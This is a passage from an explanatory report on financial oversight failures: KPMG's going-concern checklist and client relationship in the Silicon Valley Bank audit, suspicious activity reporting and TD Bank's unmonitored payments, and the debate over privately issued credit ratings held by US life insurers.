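KPMG knew that the classification might change. In October 2022 it told the Fed that it would discuss with SVB's management a one-time transfer of held-to-maturity bonds to the available-for-sale class. Pohlman said he believed the bank decided against the transfer to avoid a bad reaction from investors.

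### The going-concern checklist

On February 23, 2023, the day before KPMG signed its opinion, Pohlman approved a checklist of 64 events or conditions that might threaten SVB's survival over the next year. The auditors had answered "no" to all of them. A "yes" would have required the auditors to write down why the condition did not threaten the bank, but it would not have required a public warning. The Senate staff considered six of the answers wrong.

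| Question | What KPMG knew | KPMG's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large operating losses, or a significant fall in the value of assets used to generate cash? | The held-to-maturity bonds were worth $15.1 billion less than cost | The bonds' cash flows had not changed |
| An abrupt, unexplained change in senior management? | The chief risk officer left in April 2022, and her successor did not start until January 2023 | She stayed on as a consultant, so the change was not abrupt |
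| Significant operations exposed to volatile markets? | Many clients depended on venture capital, which had become scarce | The bank's results were consistent |
| A fundamental change in the industry? | The same downturn in venture capital | The answer was right in context |
| Regulatory inquiries into operations or financial reporting? | The Fed had sent critical letters and planned enforcement action | The answer was right in context |
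| A fall of more than 20% in the share price over 12 months? | The price fell by about 66% during 2022 | A "documentation error" |

The six are not equally convincing. The answer about the share price was plainly wrong, as KPMG admits. The one about regulators is hard to defend, because planned enforcement goes well beyond the routine examinations every bank undergoes. The first question was whether the bonds had deteriorated in value, and Pohlman accepted that they had.

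KPMG has the better argument about the chief risk officer. The question it answered "no" to listed the chair, chief executive, chief financial officer and controller as examples, but not the chief risk officer, and KPMG knew why she had left. The next question, about losing key managers without replacement, fits her departure better, but KPMG answered "no" to that as well.

KPMG pointed out that it had considered inflation, rising rates and the bank's concentrated client base in a related document. It had concluded there that the bank was not in danger because its total assets had grown slightly during 2022, from $211.3 billion to $211.8 billion. This was weak evidence because a bank can keep its total assets steady by borrowing to replace the deposits it loses. The total also included the bonds at cost, and at market prices SVB's assets would have shrunk.

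Had KPMG answered the checklist correctly, it would probably still have issued a clean opinion, since it could have explained that the bonds were safe and the bank profitable. The Senate staff do not claim to know what a fuller analysis would have changed, and they take no position on whether the audit broke auditing standards. But the checklist was one of the last points at which KPMG had to consider the bond loss, the falling share price and the venture-capital downturn together, and KPMG recorded none of them as a risk factor.

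A going-concern warning might also have started the run. Bloomberg Government's *KPMG’s Work for Silicon Valley Bank Exposes Audit Limits* (2025) notes that such warnings can drive away a struggling company's customers and suppliers, and a bank's customers can withdraw their money. An auditor therefore has a strong reason to wait until failure is nearly certain, when the warning is least useful. Jim Cox, a law professor at Duke, suggested that auditors could instead list a company's vulnerabilities alongside the facts that favor its survival. Readers would then learn about a danger before the auditor had to decide whether the company was likely to fail.

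### An auditor trying to keep a client

KPMG had audited SVB since 1994, and the bank had never asked other firms to bid. KPMG charged $10.9 million for the 2022 audit, on which more than 250 employees worked over 40,000 hours. SVB's chief accounting officer and the head of its internal audit department had both worked at KPMG.

In January 2023 the board's audit committee reappointed KPMG for one more year but decided to invite bids after that, citing the firm's long tenure and the bank's growing complexity. Pohlman e-mailed KPMG's chief operating officer, Laura Newinski, within an hour of learning this, and later met SVB's chief financial officer for drinks. Greg Becker, the bank's chief executive, suggested that KPMG sponsor a women's cycling team linked to SVB for $3 million to $4 million, and Newinski replied that the firm was interested. On February 21, three days before KPMG signed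 the opinion, Newinski joined a closed session of the audit committee without telling its chair in advance.

The Senate staff could not say whether any of this affected the auditors' objectivity, and there is no direct evidence that it did. KPMG had also answered "no" to every question on the checklist for First Republic, another bank that failed that spring, so answering this way was not limited to a team at risk of losing its client.

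On March 9 KPMG signed a letter about SVB's finances for Goldman Sachs, the investment bank organizing the share sale. The letter used figures up to February 28. KPMG never issued it, and Pohlman said he would not have issued it once he knew about the run.

### Whether anyone was misled

KPMG has defended its audit since the bank failed. City AM's *KPMG stands behind audit of Silicon Valley Bank* quotes Paul Knopp, head of KPMG's American business, as saying that the firm believed it had followed all professional standards and that auditors cannot know how customers will react to later events. KPMG also told the Senate staff that bank regulators, whose job was to judge the bank's safety, had considered it unlikely to fail. Kris Bennatti, who runs an investment research firm, told Bloomberg Government that SVB had described its risks in its annual filing and that the Senate report misunderstood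 the purpose of an audit.

The bond loss was public. SVB's balance sheet gave both the cost and the market value of its held-to-maturity bonds, so an investor could find the $15.1 billion loss by subtraction. American banks also report both figures in the Call Report. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had been warning about the loss since January. On February 22 the *Financial Times* reported that it exceeded the bank's total profits over three decades. Pohlman sent that article to colleagues the day before he approved the checklist.

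SVB's disclosure still had serious gaps. Outsiders could not see the EVE results the bank had deleted, the change to its model or the examiners' findings. The capital ratio also counted the bonds at cost. In the terms used earlier, this ratio was the report that failed, mainly by omission, and the change to the deposit assumption was rule-fitting against the bank's own limit.

Some depositors presumably did not read the accounts, but a start-up that read them still would not have known what to do. If most other depositors stayed, the bank could hold its bonds until they were repaid in full, and the start-up's money was probably safe. If most left, the last to withdraw could lose a lot. The $15 billion in bond losses made a run possible, but depositors could not tell from that figure when one would start. The announcement of March 8 gave them a reason to expect one.

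The larger failure was that SVB's managers and supervisors did not act on the risk, though they had the power to do so and more information than the public. SVB's stock-market value was about $44 billion in January 2022, when its EVE measure had already breached its limit and rates had barely moved. Selling $5 billion of new shares then would have given new investors about 10% of the company. By early 2023 its value had dropped to $17 billion, and raising the same sum would have given them about 23%. In late 2021 SVB could also have sold or hedged its long-term bonds at a much smaller loss. The published bond loss became alarming only after these cheaper options had gone, whereas EVE had breached its limit while they were still available. Management responded to the breach by changing the measure, and supervisors did not force the bank to change its bond holdings.

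### Changes since 2023

The held-to-maturity accounting category appears to have survived, since Senate staff described its rules as current in September 2025. In July 2023, American regulators proposed that banks with at least $100 billion in assets count gains and losses on available-for-sale bonds in their regulatory capital, because many had been allowed to exclude them. The proposal would have left out held-to-maturity bonds, and so most of SVB's loss. Regulators had not adopted it when they issued their new package in March 2026.

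Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023) reports that Barr promised to revisit the stress-testing and liquidity rules for banks above the same $100 billion threshold. The Fed also accepted the inspector general's recommendations, including guidance for examiners on using financial indicators as well as judging risk management. In November 2025 it published principles under which examiners are to put material financial risks ahead of procedures and documentation. This addresses one of the faults in its supervision of SVB, but examiners who concentrate on current losses could miss a weak process that will cause later losses.

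In August 2023 the SEC's chief accountant criticized auditors and managers who focused too narrowly on risks that directly affect financial reporting. After the bank failures, the PCAOB reviewed bank audits and reported in September 2024, without naming the firms, that some auditors had not reconsidered their risk or going-concern assessments as markets changed.

In May 2024 the PCAOB adopted AS 1000, the standard on auditors' general duties described earlier, and a new quality control standard for audit firms. It postponed the quality control standard in August 2025. In September 2025, the Senate staff wrote that KPMG had faced no meaningful consequences for these audits. They recommended that companies change audit firms periodically and that Congress make enforcement against auditors public.

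## Money-laundering controls: millions of reports and TD Bank's unmonitored payments

American banks must also report customers they suspect of money laundering, which means moving the proceeds of crime so that they look lawful. The banks file suspicious activity reports (SARs) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and police and prosecutors can search them.

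### From alert to report

An older rule requires banks to report every cash transaction of more than $10,000 in a day, so launderers split their deposits to stay below the threshold. The economist Előd Takáts explains in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006) that the government therefore added the suspicious activity report (SAR) in 1996 and deliberately left "suspicious" vague, so that criminals could not rely on a simple rule.

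At a large bank, software does most of the screening. The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD Bank accepted when it pleaded guilty in October 2024, describes the usual path:

1. The software runs payments through a set of rules, called scenarios. One might look for accounts that receive more than $10,000 in five days.
2. A payment or series of payments that fits a scenario sets off an alert.
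3. An analyst reviews the alert and either closes it or passes it on for investigation.
4. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank files a SAR.

Branch staff can also refer a customer to the investigators. If the software doesn't screen a payment, the bank depends on an employee noticing it.

FinCEN leaves most inspections to the banks' ordinary supervisors. A bank's anti-money-laundering program must include internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training, independent testing and checks on who its customers are. Examiners can confirm that all five exist and criticize how they work without learning how much criminal money passes through the bank.

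### How many reports anyone uses

Banks and other firms filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions.

There is no official figure for the share of SARs that investigators use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that law enforcement agencies largely do not record their use of these reports or how the reports affect cases. FinCEN therefore cannot tell banks which reports helped. Agencies ran almost 64 million searches in 2025, but federal agencies with integrated access to the data ran about 96% of them, and FinCEN does not track what agencies do with the data they download.

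The best evidence comes from two agencies. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found that the main subject appeared in at least one bank report of any type in 88.6% of the cases they opened in 2025. Only 11.7% of their investigations began with such a report. Of those, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report (SAR), so SARs started about one in ten investigations overall.

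The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) counted about 20,000 SARs on people it was investigating in five of its programs, or 0.4% of a year's filings. This count understates total use because it leaves out other programs and agencies, and because a SAR can become useful years later. The IRS figure of 88.6% probably overstates the reports' value, since a report about a suspect may have added nothing to the case.

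FinCEN's own survey is much more favorable. About 90% of roughly 1,400 users said the data helped them identify new leads, though FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement users of FinCEN's database had opened only 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 through 2023. That figure does not apply to SARs, which banks file because they suspect something.

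### Crying wolf

The government can fine a bank for failing to report laundering, but a bank that reports an innocent customer loses only the time spent writing the report. Takáts modeled how banks respond to these incentives.

In the model, a bank examines a payment and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is laundering. It files a report or stays silent, and the report cannot convey how strong the suspicion is. The government investigates, and fines the bank if it proves laundering in a payment that the bank did not report. The bank therefore files whenever

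chance of laundering × chance that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of filing

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments, of which 100 are laundering, and its signal for detecting laundering is right 90% of the time. The signal marks 90 of the laundering payments as suspicious, along with 990 of the 9,900 honest ones. A marked payment has a 1 in 12 chance of being laundering, and an unmarked one has a 1 in 892 chance. Suppose also that monitoring is cheap, a report costs $100 to file, the government uncovers 1% of unreported laundering, and investigators have time to look into 540 payments.

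| Fine | Expected fine for not reporting a suspicious payment | Expected fine for not reporting an ordinary one | Payments reported | Laundering payments investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | 0 | About 5 |
| $1 million | $833 | $11 | 1,080 | 45 |
| $10 million | $8,333 | $112 | 10,000 | About 5 |

With a fine of $1 million, the bank reports only suspicious payments. Investigators can look into half of them and catch half of the 90 launderers. With a fine of $10 million, reporting every payment is cheaper for the bank. Investigators then choose at random, as they would with no reports, but the bank has spent $1 million on filing. In Takáts's version, the government can also adjust how hard it investigates, and the result is the same.

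He proposes lower fines, or a fee for each report so that banks think before filing. He also argues that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because a government that is more worried about laundering will investigate harder, and that alone makes it riskier for a bank not to report. The same reasoning applies to other reporting rules that penalize failing to report but not reporting too much, possibly including incident reporting by AI developers.

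His evidence comes from national totals. FinCEN's fines for failures to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", in which banks filed reports to protect themselves whether or not the activity was suspicious.

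This pattern fits the model but doesn't prove it, because prosecutors may have turned to other crimes after 1999 and the totals don't show whether the average report got worse. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses better data, from Italy, and compares banks' reports before and after official inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. More pressure can therefore produce useful reports, at least until fines become excessive.

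The model also assumes that investigators use reports to choose whom to investigate. Most IRS investigations start from other sources, and agents then search the reports for names they already have. Unnecessary reports do little harm to those searches but more to the search for new suspects, so over-reporting probably matters most for the one IRS case in ten that starts with a SAR.

### What TD Bank left out

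TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States and part of Canada's Toronto-Dominion group, had the opposite problem. From January 2018 to April 2024, its software did not screen 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, which was 92% of all its transactions and 74% of their total value. The software skipped all domestic electronic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries wages and bill payments, as well as most checks and transfers between TD accounts. Many of these payments carried little risk, but after 2008 the bank never systematically reviewed whether it was still safe to ignore them.

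The Department of Justice describes a program at TD Bank that "appeared adequate on paper", with a qualified officer, written policies and some working controls. But the bank added no new monitoring scenarios from 2014 until late 2022 and removed at least nine.

TD Bank's controls on Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, existed but did not work. In 2020 the bank added Zelle payments to two monitoring scenarios written for wire transfers, which flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in any 30 days, so a customer would have had to use almost a whole month's allowance in five days to set off an alert. In July 2021 TD executives told the OCC, the bank's federal supervisor, that they were monitoring Zelle with scenarios, which was literally true.

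Cost was a main reason for the gaps. Senior executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", under which no department's budget was to grow from year to year. TD spent less on its American anti-money-laundering work in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, although its profits rose by about 26% over that period. In 2019 managers postponed a project to develop new scenarios because it meant "new data and a lot of work effort".

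According to the agreed facts, at least $671 million was laundered through the bank, although the amounts for the three networks they describe add up to about $636 million.

| Network | Moved through TD | What the bank reported |
|---|---|---|
| Da Ying Sze and associates, who deposited cash in other people's accounts | About $474 million | 564 cash reports that did not name Sze as the person making the transaction, and SARs that left him out |
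| Shell companies that claimed to trade in jewelry and precious metals | About $123 million | No SAR for 13 months, until law enforcement alerted the bank |
| A group that withdrew cash from machines in Colombia | More than $39 million | SARs on some customers who used this method |

Sze sometimes deposited more than $1 million in cash in a day, and gave branch staff over $57,000 in gift cards. One employee asked how this was not money laundering, and a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Some branches referred him to the bank's investigators. In 2020 the understaffed team that handled referrals began telling branches to stop sending new ones about certain customers, including Sze's network, unless the customers' behavior changed or continued beyond 60 days. Several branch employees took this to mean that the bank was comfortable with the activity.

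In the Colombian case, the bank's analysts recognized the method in 2019 and recommended changes to how branches opened accounts. Managers abandoned the changes, partly to avoid inconveniencing customers. The bank filed reports on some of those involved, so a supervisor who only counted reports would have thought it was doing its duty. But withdrawals from its accounts at Colombian cash machines rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. Prosecutors tied five TD employees to the scheme.

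The bank's program produced too many alerts in some cases and too few in others. In 2019 a consultant found that outdated settings were generating so many alerts that staff had less time for high-risk customers. Meanwhile, the jewelry companies deposited $122 million in cash in one account without setting off any alert. A monitoring scenario that TD had switched off around 2011 would have produced about 161 alerts.

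TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering program, file inaccurate cash reports and launder money. The Justice Department's share of the settlement was a $1.43 billion fine and a $452 million forfeiture. Penalties from FinCEN, the OCC and the Federal Reserve brought the total to $3.1 billion, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the bank admitted only what it had already admitted in the plea agreements. The group's chief executive, Bharat Masrani, said the failures "took place on my watch" and apologized to all stakeholders, according to Westfair Online.

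### Warnings without consequences

In the earlier cases, the people who checked a report accepted it or let it stand. TD Bank doesn't fit that pattern well, because several of the people who checked the bank objected.

| Year | Who warned | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | OCC | The bank needed procedures for adding scenarios as risks changed |
| 2015 | OCC | It should monitor high-risk customers more closely |
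| 2018 | OCC | Delays to technology projects were behind nearly all its open problems |
| 2018 | Internal audit | Scenarios for high-risk countries used an outdated list |
| 2020 | Internal audit | The bank still had no procedure for adding scenarios |

Consultants criticized the program in 2018, 2019 and 2021. Internal audit's findings and the plans to fix them went to the boards of directors, and the findings from 2020 were still open a year later.

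After the OCC's 2015 finding, TD executives told examiners in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that new scenarios for high-risk customers were in development. The bank had put the project on hold in October 2016, revived it briefly in early 2017, then stopped it again, partly because of cost. It never introduced the scenarios. It is unclear from the agreed facts whether examiners asked to see one running or knew that most payments went unscreened.

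The bank also had little financial reason to comply. In 2013 the OCC and FinCEN fined it $37.5 million for failing to report about $900 million of suspicious activity linked to a Ponzi scheme. The agreed facts mention no further penalty until 2024. In Takáts's terms, TD was behaving like a bank that expects small fines, so lower fines are not the answer for every bank. The $3.1 billion settlement gave TD a stronger financial reason to comply, but only after the laundering had taken place.

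Like the supervisory findings that Silicon Valley Bank left unresolved, the warnings did not force TD to act. They would have had more effect with a deadline, a test of whether the repair worked, and a penalty for missing the deadline, such as a ban on launching new payment services. TD launched Zelle in 2017 and did not screen any Zelle payments until 2020.

### Judging programs by their results

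In April 2025 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, promised changes that would focus anti-money-laundering work on national security and higher-risk areas, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. On April 7, 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule to do this. Bessent said in FinCEN's announcement that Washington had long asked banks to measure success by "the volume of paperwork".

FinCEN (2026) describes the proposed rule's aim as effectiveness "rather than mere technical compliance". Banks could move staff and money from lower-risk customers to higher-risk ones. The rule would also separate the design of a bank's program from its operation. Once a bank had properly set up its program, supervisors could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it, and they would have to consult FinCEN first. The Federal Reserve stayed out of the joint proposal at first but published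 its own version in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Banks were still waiting for a final rule in September, according to American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026).

The consultancy K2 Integrity calls the proposal "a small but meaningful step" and says its success depends partly on consistent supervision and clearer standards of effectiveness. The Cato Institute (2026) criticizes the reporting system itself. It argues that bank reports have lost value for four years in a row, citing the falling share of IRS investigations that begin with one. Cato says 11.7% began with a SAR, although FinCEN's figure covers all bank reports. The trend may still be real, but the share doesn't count reports that help in investigations that began some other way.

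The proposal addresses a real fault, since a bank that fears punishment for any missing document has good reason to file reports defensively. But effectiveness is hard to judge while agencies keep so little record of which reports they use. Unless they keep better records, examiners may end up checking documents that describe the program as effective.

TD Bank is a useful test of the rule. Supervisors could probably still have acted on software that ignored 92% of transactions, because that is a failure of either design or operation. It is less clear that they could have acted on the earlier warnings. The lack of a procedure for adding scenarios was an early sign of the failure that followed, but a bank could have defended it as a technical fault. TD could also have presented its decision not to screen domestic transfers as a sensible focus on higher risks, although its own staff had rated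 those transfers a medium risk since 2012, largely because nobody was monitoring them.

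## US life insurers: privately issued credit ratings as the measure of risk

American life insurers hold about $4 trillion of bonds, and a growing share of them have credit ratings that only a few people are allowed to see. A high rating lets an insurer hold less capital, much as a low estimate of default risk did for banks under Basel II. Several researchers and public bodies suspect that the private ratings are too high, but insurers and some of the agencies that issue the ratings disagree. No collapse or guilty plea has settled the dispute, so this case tests whether outsiders can recognise an understated risk before losses occur.

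A life insurer collects premiums, promises payments that may come due decades later, and invests the money in the meantime, mostly in bonds. The states regulate insurers and share rules and analysts through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC).

### From a rating to required capital

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to default. Grades run from AAA down to D, and plus and minus signs divide most of them into steps called notches. Bonds rated BBB- or better count as investment grade.

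The rating determines an insurer's capital in three steps:

1. A rating agency registered with the SEC grades the bond.
2. The NAIC converts the grade into one of 20 designations. Its own analysts, the Securities Valuation Office (SVO), normally don't review the bond, because of an exemption that the Alternative Credit Council's *Comment letter on Revised Proposed P&P Manual Amendment* (2024) dates to 2004.
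3. Each designation has a charge, the percentage of the bond's stated value that the insurer must hold as capital.

Until 2021 there were only six categories, and a BB+ bond had the same 4.46% charge as a BB- bond. *Market Knows Best*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), gives the charges under the new scale as 3.151% for BB+ and 6.017% for BB-. The Royal Gazette puts the capital for $100 million of BBB bonds at about $1.5 million.

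| Rating | Notches below BBB | Capital for a $100 million bond |
|---|---|---|
| BBB | 0 | About $1.5 million |
| BB+ | 2 | $3.2 million |
| BB- | 4 | $6.0 million |

Suppose an agency rates a bond BBB, but its real risk is two notches worse, at BB+. The insurer then holds less than half the capital it should. If the rating is three notches too high, the right grade is BB, which has a charge somewhere between the last two rows, and the insurer holds between a quarter and a half of what it needs. (The full formula also adjusts for how diversified the insurer's portfolio is.)

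The NAIC has to treat a BBB rating from one agency as equal to a BBB from any other, so an insurer can lower its capital requirement without selling any bonds by having a more generous agency rate them.

### Ratings that few people see

For most public ratings, the company that issues the bond pays the rating agency, which gives the agency a reason to please the company. But investors can compare a published rating with the bond's price and with later defaults, and an agency that is often wrong may lose their trust.

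A private letter rating removes most of that check. The agency gives the rating only to the issuer and a specified group of investors, and a contract limits further disclosure, according to the NAIC's *Private Credit Characteristics*. Accounts differ on who pays. ThinkAdvisor (2025) describes a simpler, cheaper process that issuers use, while Drexler and Polacek describe ratings that investors buy. Earlier research found that investors who pay for ratings get stricter ones, because they want to know the risk. But an insurer also wants a low capital charge, so in this market either payer gains from a higher rating.

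Drexler and Polacek report that life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold, to $478 billion in 2025, or 8% of the assets in their general accounts. Zawacki (2026), using market values, counted $366 billion at the end of 2024 and $408 billion by September 2025. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) reports that the private ratings insurers filed with the NAIC rose from 3,879 in 2023 to 8,229 in 2024, or from 25% to 42% of all the filings the NAIC reviewed. It also cites an SEC finding that small and mid-sized agencies issued more than 80% of the private ratings insurers used.

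The early growth in ratings of private securities came from specialised agencies, not from the three largest, Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Institutional Investor cites an International Monetary Fund count in which the three largest rated roughly 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialised agencies rose from roughly 2,000 to about 7,000.

Insurers say they use private ratings to keep sensitive information confidential, which is plausible when a borrower has only a handful of lenders and publishes no accounts. Drexler and Polacek tested this explanation using the new capital charges, which insurers had known about since 2017 and which raised some insurers' requirements more than others'. If confidentiality were the motive, insurers facing larger and smaller increases should have used private ratings about equally. But among large insurers, those facing larger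 increases turned to private ratings more, starting in 2018. This difference had disappeared by 2025 while total holdings were still growing, so the capital rule probably explains the early growth better than the recent growth.

### The NAIC's comparison and its withdrawal

The best-known evidence that private ratings are generous comes from a 2024 NAIC analysis of securities that had moved from an SVO designation to a private letter rating. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reports that 109 securities made the move in 2023 and that about 97% received a better grade. The private rating was 2.74 notches higher on average, up from 2.375 in 2020. The gap was 3.01 notches at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*.

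The sample has a serious weakness because an insurer whose bond already has a designation gains little from a new rating unless it is higher. Bonds that an agency would have rated the same as the SVO did, or lower, would therefore rarely appear. The 109 securities are also equivalent to less than 3% of that year's private-letter filings. The comparison is good evidence that some bonds could get a better grade by switching to a private rating, but it does not show that the average private rating is 2.74 notches too high.

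Fitch used the NAIC's figures in a December 2024 report critical of smaller agencies. KBRA, one of those agencies, accused Fitch of using retracted data to enter a growing market, and said the retraction had come months before. In a notice dated May 15, 2025, the NAIC (2025) said it had removed its own report for "further editorial work to clarify the analysis presented" and was concerned that readers could misconstrue the information. It did not say in the notice that the figures were wrong. A Financial Times column, *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?*, blames the removal on a backlash from private capital groups and newer agencies.

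Fitch republished its report four days after the notice. A spokesperson told The DESK that Fitch had also relied on 2022 NAIC studies that reached similar conclusions, and that it would update its analysis if the NAIC provided new information. Fitch and KBRA compete for the same customers, so neither is a neutral judge of the data.

In October 2025, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, warned about privately issued ratings without relying on the NAIC's sample. *The transformation of the life insurance industry* (Aquilina, Garavito and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy prevents outside checks and makes it easier to shop for a rating, and that smaller agencies may have commercial reasons to give generous ratings. This can lead to "inflated assessments of creditworthiness" and too little capital, according to the paper. It does not measure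 how inflated the ratings are, and it presents its authors' views rather than the bank's.

They also found that private letter ratings covered 23% of investments at insurers linked to private equity firms, compared with 8% at other insurers. Private equity firms often arrange the loans that their insurers buy, so they can earn fees on a loan and also benefit from its high rating.

### What defaults and prices show

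Two studies published in 2026 compare privately and publicly rated bonds of the same grade. Drexler and Polacek counted defaults from 2021 to 2025 on bonds that insurers had bought since 2020. Investment-grade bonds with private ratings defaulted at 0.43% a year, against 0.09% for those with public ratings. Below investment grade, the rates were about the same, at 0.80% and 0.87%.

Privately rated bonds were an estimated 0.5 percentage points more likely to default, after adjusting for features such as maturity and seniority. That is about the difference one rating notch would explain. For the safer half of the bonds, the estimated difference was 1.3 points, or about three notches. Only 64 privately rated issues defaulted, and the 0.5-point estimate is borderline statistically significant.

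The bonds' prices were a better guide to risk than their ratings. Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than comparable publicly rated bonds of the same grade. When Drexler and Polacek compared bonds that paid similar interest, the difference in default rates between the two groups almost disappeared. Insurers apparently earned interest that reflected the real risk while holding capital based on the ratings, much like the German banks that Behn and colleagues studied.

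Some of the extra interest compensates investors for the fact that privately rated bonds are harder to sell. Drexler and Polacek attribute up to 0.47 points of the gap to this. Treating the whole gap as hidden default risk would therefore exaggerate how inflated the ratings are. Poor liquidity is still a danger to an insurer that needs cash, as it was for Silicon Valley Bank, but credit ratings aren't meant to measure it.

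The second study, *Rating Without Market Discipline* by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi, uses impairments instead of defaults. Impairments are write-downs that insurers must record when they no longer consider a credit loss temporary. Swedroe reports in *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks* that the study covers 650 life insurers from 2018 through 2025 and finds that privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to suffer an impairment within a year as publicly rated bonds of the same grade. Li, Oh and Ricciardi estimate that the private ratings understate risk by 2.5 to 3.3 notches.

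Lowering every private rating by two notches would have raised the capital insurers were required to hold by an average of $4.5 billion in each year from 2021 to 2025. The study also gives a five-year total of $22.6 billion, but this probably counts much of the same missing capital several times, since capital held against a bond one year can be held against it the next.

Li and colleagues compared bonds from the same issuer and found the gap concentrated below investment grade, where Drexler and Polacek found almost none. The two studies measured different events and made different comparisons, which may explain the conflict. A regulator who wanted to correct the ratings would not yet know which grades to adjust, and lowering them all by two notches could penalise many that are accurate. Neither result is final, since one study is a working paper and the other had not been peer reviewed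 when it appeared in June, according to Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026).

### The replies of insurers and agencies

Private Equity Wire reports that KBRA published a rebuttal, *Much Ado About Nothing*, arguing that the study's main conclusions rest on assumptions that go beyond its data. KBRA also says that a higher capital charge is not the same as a credit loss. Industry groups say insurers have managed private credit successfully for decades and through several market cycles.

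Realised losses have been low. Even the loss rates that Li and colleagues considered unexpectedly high were below 1%, though in fairly good years. This is reassuring about insurers' current health, but insurers hold capital for bad years, and in a good year an investment will usually survive whether its BBB rating is accurate or inflated. Borrowers can also postpone a visible default by adding interest to their debt instead of paying it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), which monitors risks to the world's financial system, reports that more private borrowers are using these payment-in-kind arrangements.

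The argument that private assets differ from public ones is stronger. A private lender may negotiate better collateral or closer control over the borrower, and two competent analysts can reach different grades. The Structured Finance Association (2023) gave the example of a security whose rating agency assumes the collateral will gain 10% in value, while the SVO assumes no gain. The SVO's grade would be lower, but that alone would not make the grade right. The association objected that the SVO and a single state could then impose the lower grade on insurers in other states, and it wanted a fair, open forum where insurers and agencies could defend their ratings.

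Reinsurance News reports data from the insurance rating agency AM Best showing that over 70% of insurers' bank loans with private letter ratings were investment grade, while 54.7% of those without were below investment grade. These figures fit either side's account. The loans with private letter ratings may be safer, or the agencies that rated them may be more lenient, and only later defaults can show which.

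### The mortgage ratings before 2008

Critics often compare private ratings with the ratings of mortgage securities before 2008. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the pool, ranked by who would be paid first. For example, senior investors might own 80% of the pool and lose nothing until losses exceeded 20%. Junior investors might own a slice that absorbed losses between 4% and 6% of the pool, and an agency might rate that slice BBB.

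Banks then bought BBB slices from many pools, put them into a new pool called a collateralised debt obligation, and divided it in the same way. Its senior claim could get an AAA rating if the agency assumed that few of the original pools would lose more than 4 at the same time. Investors in the new pool would lose nothing if every original pool lost only 3. But if house prices fell across the country and every pool lost 6, the BBB slices and the AAA claim on them would all be worthless. The AAA rating therefore depended heavily on the agency's assumption about how many pools would suffer large losses at once.

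Senator Elizabeth Warren drew the comparison in letters to the agencies in July 2025. She warned that inflated ratings become more likely if companies can "shop around", according to Alternative Credit Investor's *US Senator writes to ratings agencies after reports of ‘inflating’ private credit* (2025). The incentives are similar, and some privately rated securities also divide a pool of loans by priority of repayment. But the agencies published their mortgage ratings, and investors still relied on them. Publishing private ratings would make errors easier to find, but it would not guarantee that anyone found them in time.

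Regulators added safeguards for securitisations after the crisis. Insurance Journal's *Private Credit Ratings Face Fresh Scrutiny From Global Watchdogs* (2025) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that FSB officials are concerned because these rules do not cover private credit ratings.

### Where matters stand in October 2026

Since 2022 the NAIC has required insurers to file a report giving the rating agency's reasons for each private rating. From 2024 a missing report could leave a bond with a designation equivalent to CCC and a capital charge of 23.8%. Even so, a "very large number" of private ratings lacked the report at one recent year-end, according to NAIC (2025) meeting papers that proposed a 90-day filing deadline. Filing the report would let the SVO examine a rating, but it would not show that the rating was right.

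A stronger measure would let the NAIC's analysts override a rating they consider too optimistic. Mondaq reported that an NAIC committee adopted the procedure on August 29, 2024. It was due to start in January 2026. KBRA said in June 2026 that the start had been delayed, but Drexler and Polacek describe the power as already in effect. Insurers will start reporting private placements in more detail in their accounts for the end of 2026.

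*NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that in September the NAIC was planning further checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance. *Life insurers’ fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from Moody's that rated note feeders save capital but carry untested credit risk. These vehicles invest in a private fund and issue rated notes to insurers, which then hold a bond instead of a stake in the fund.

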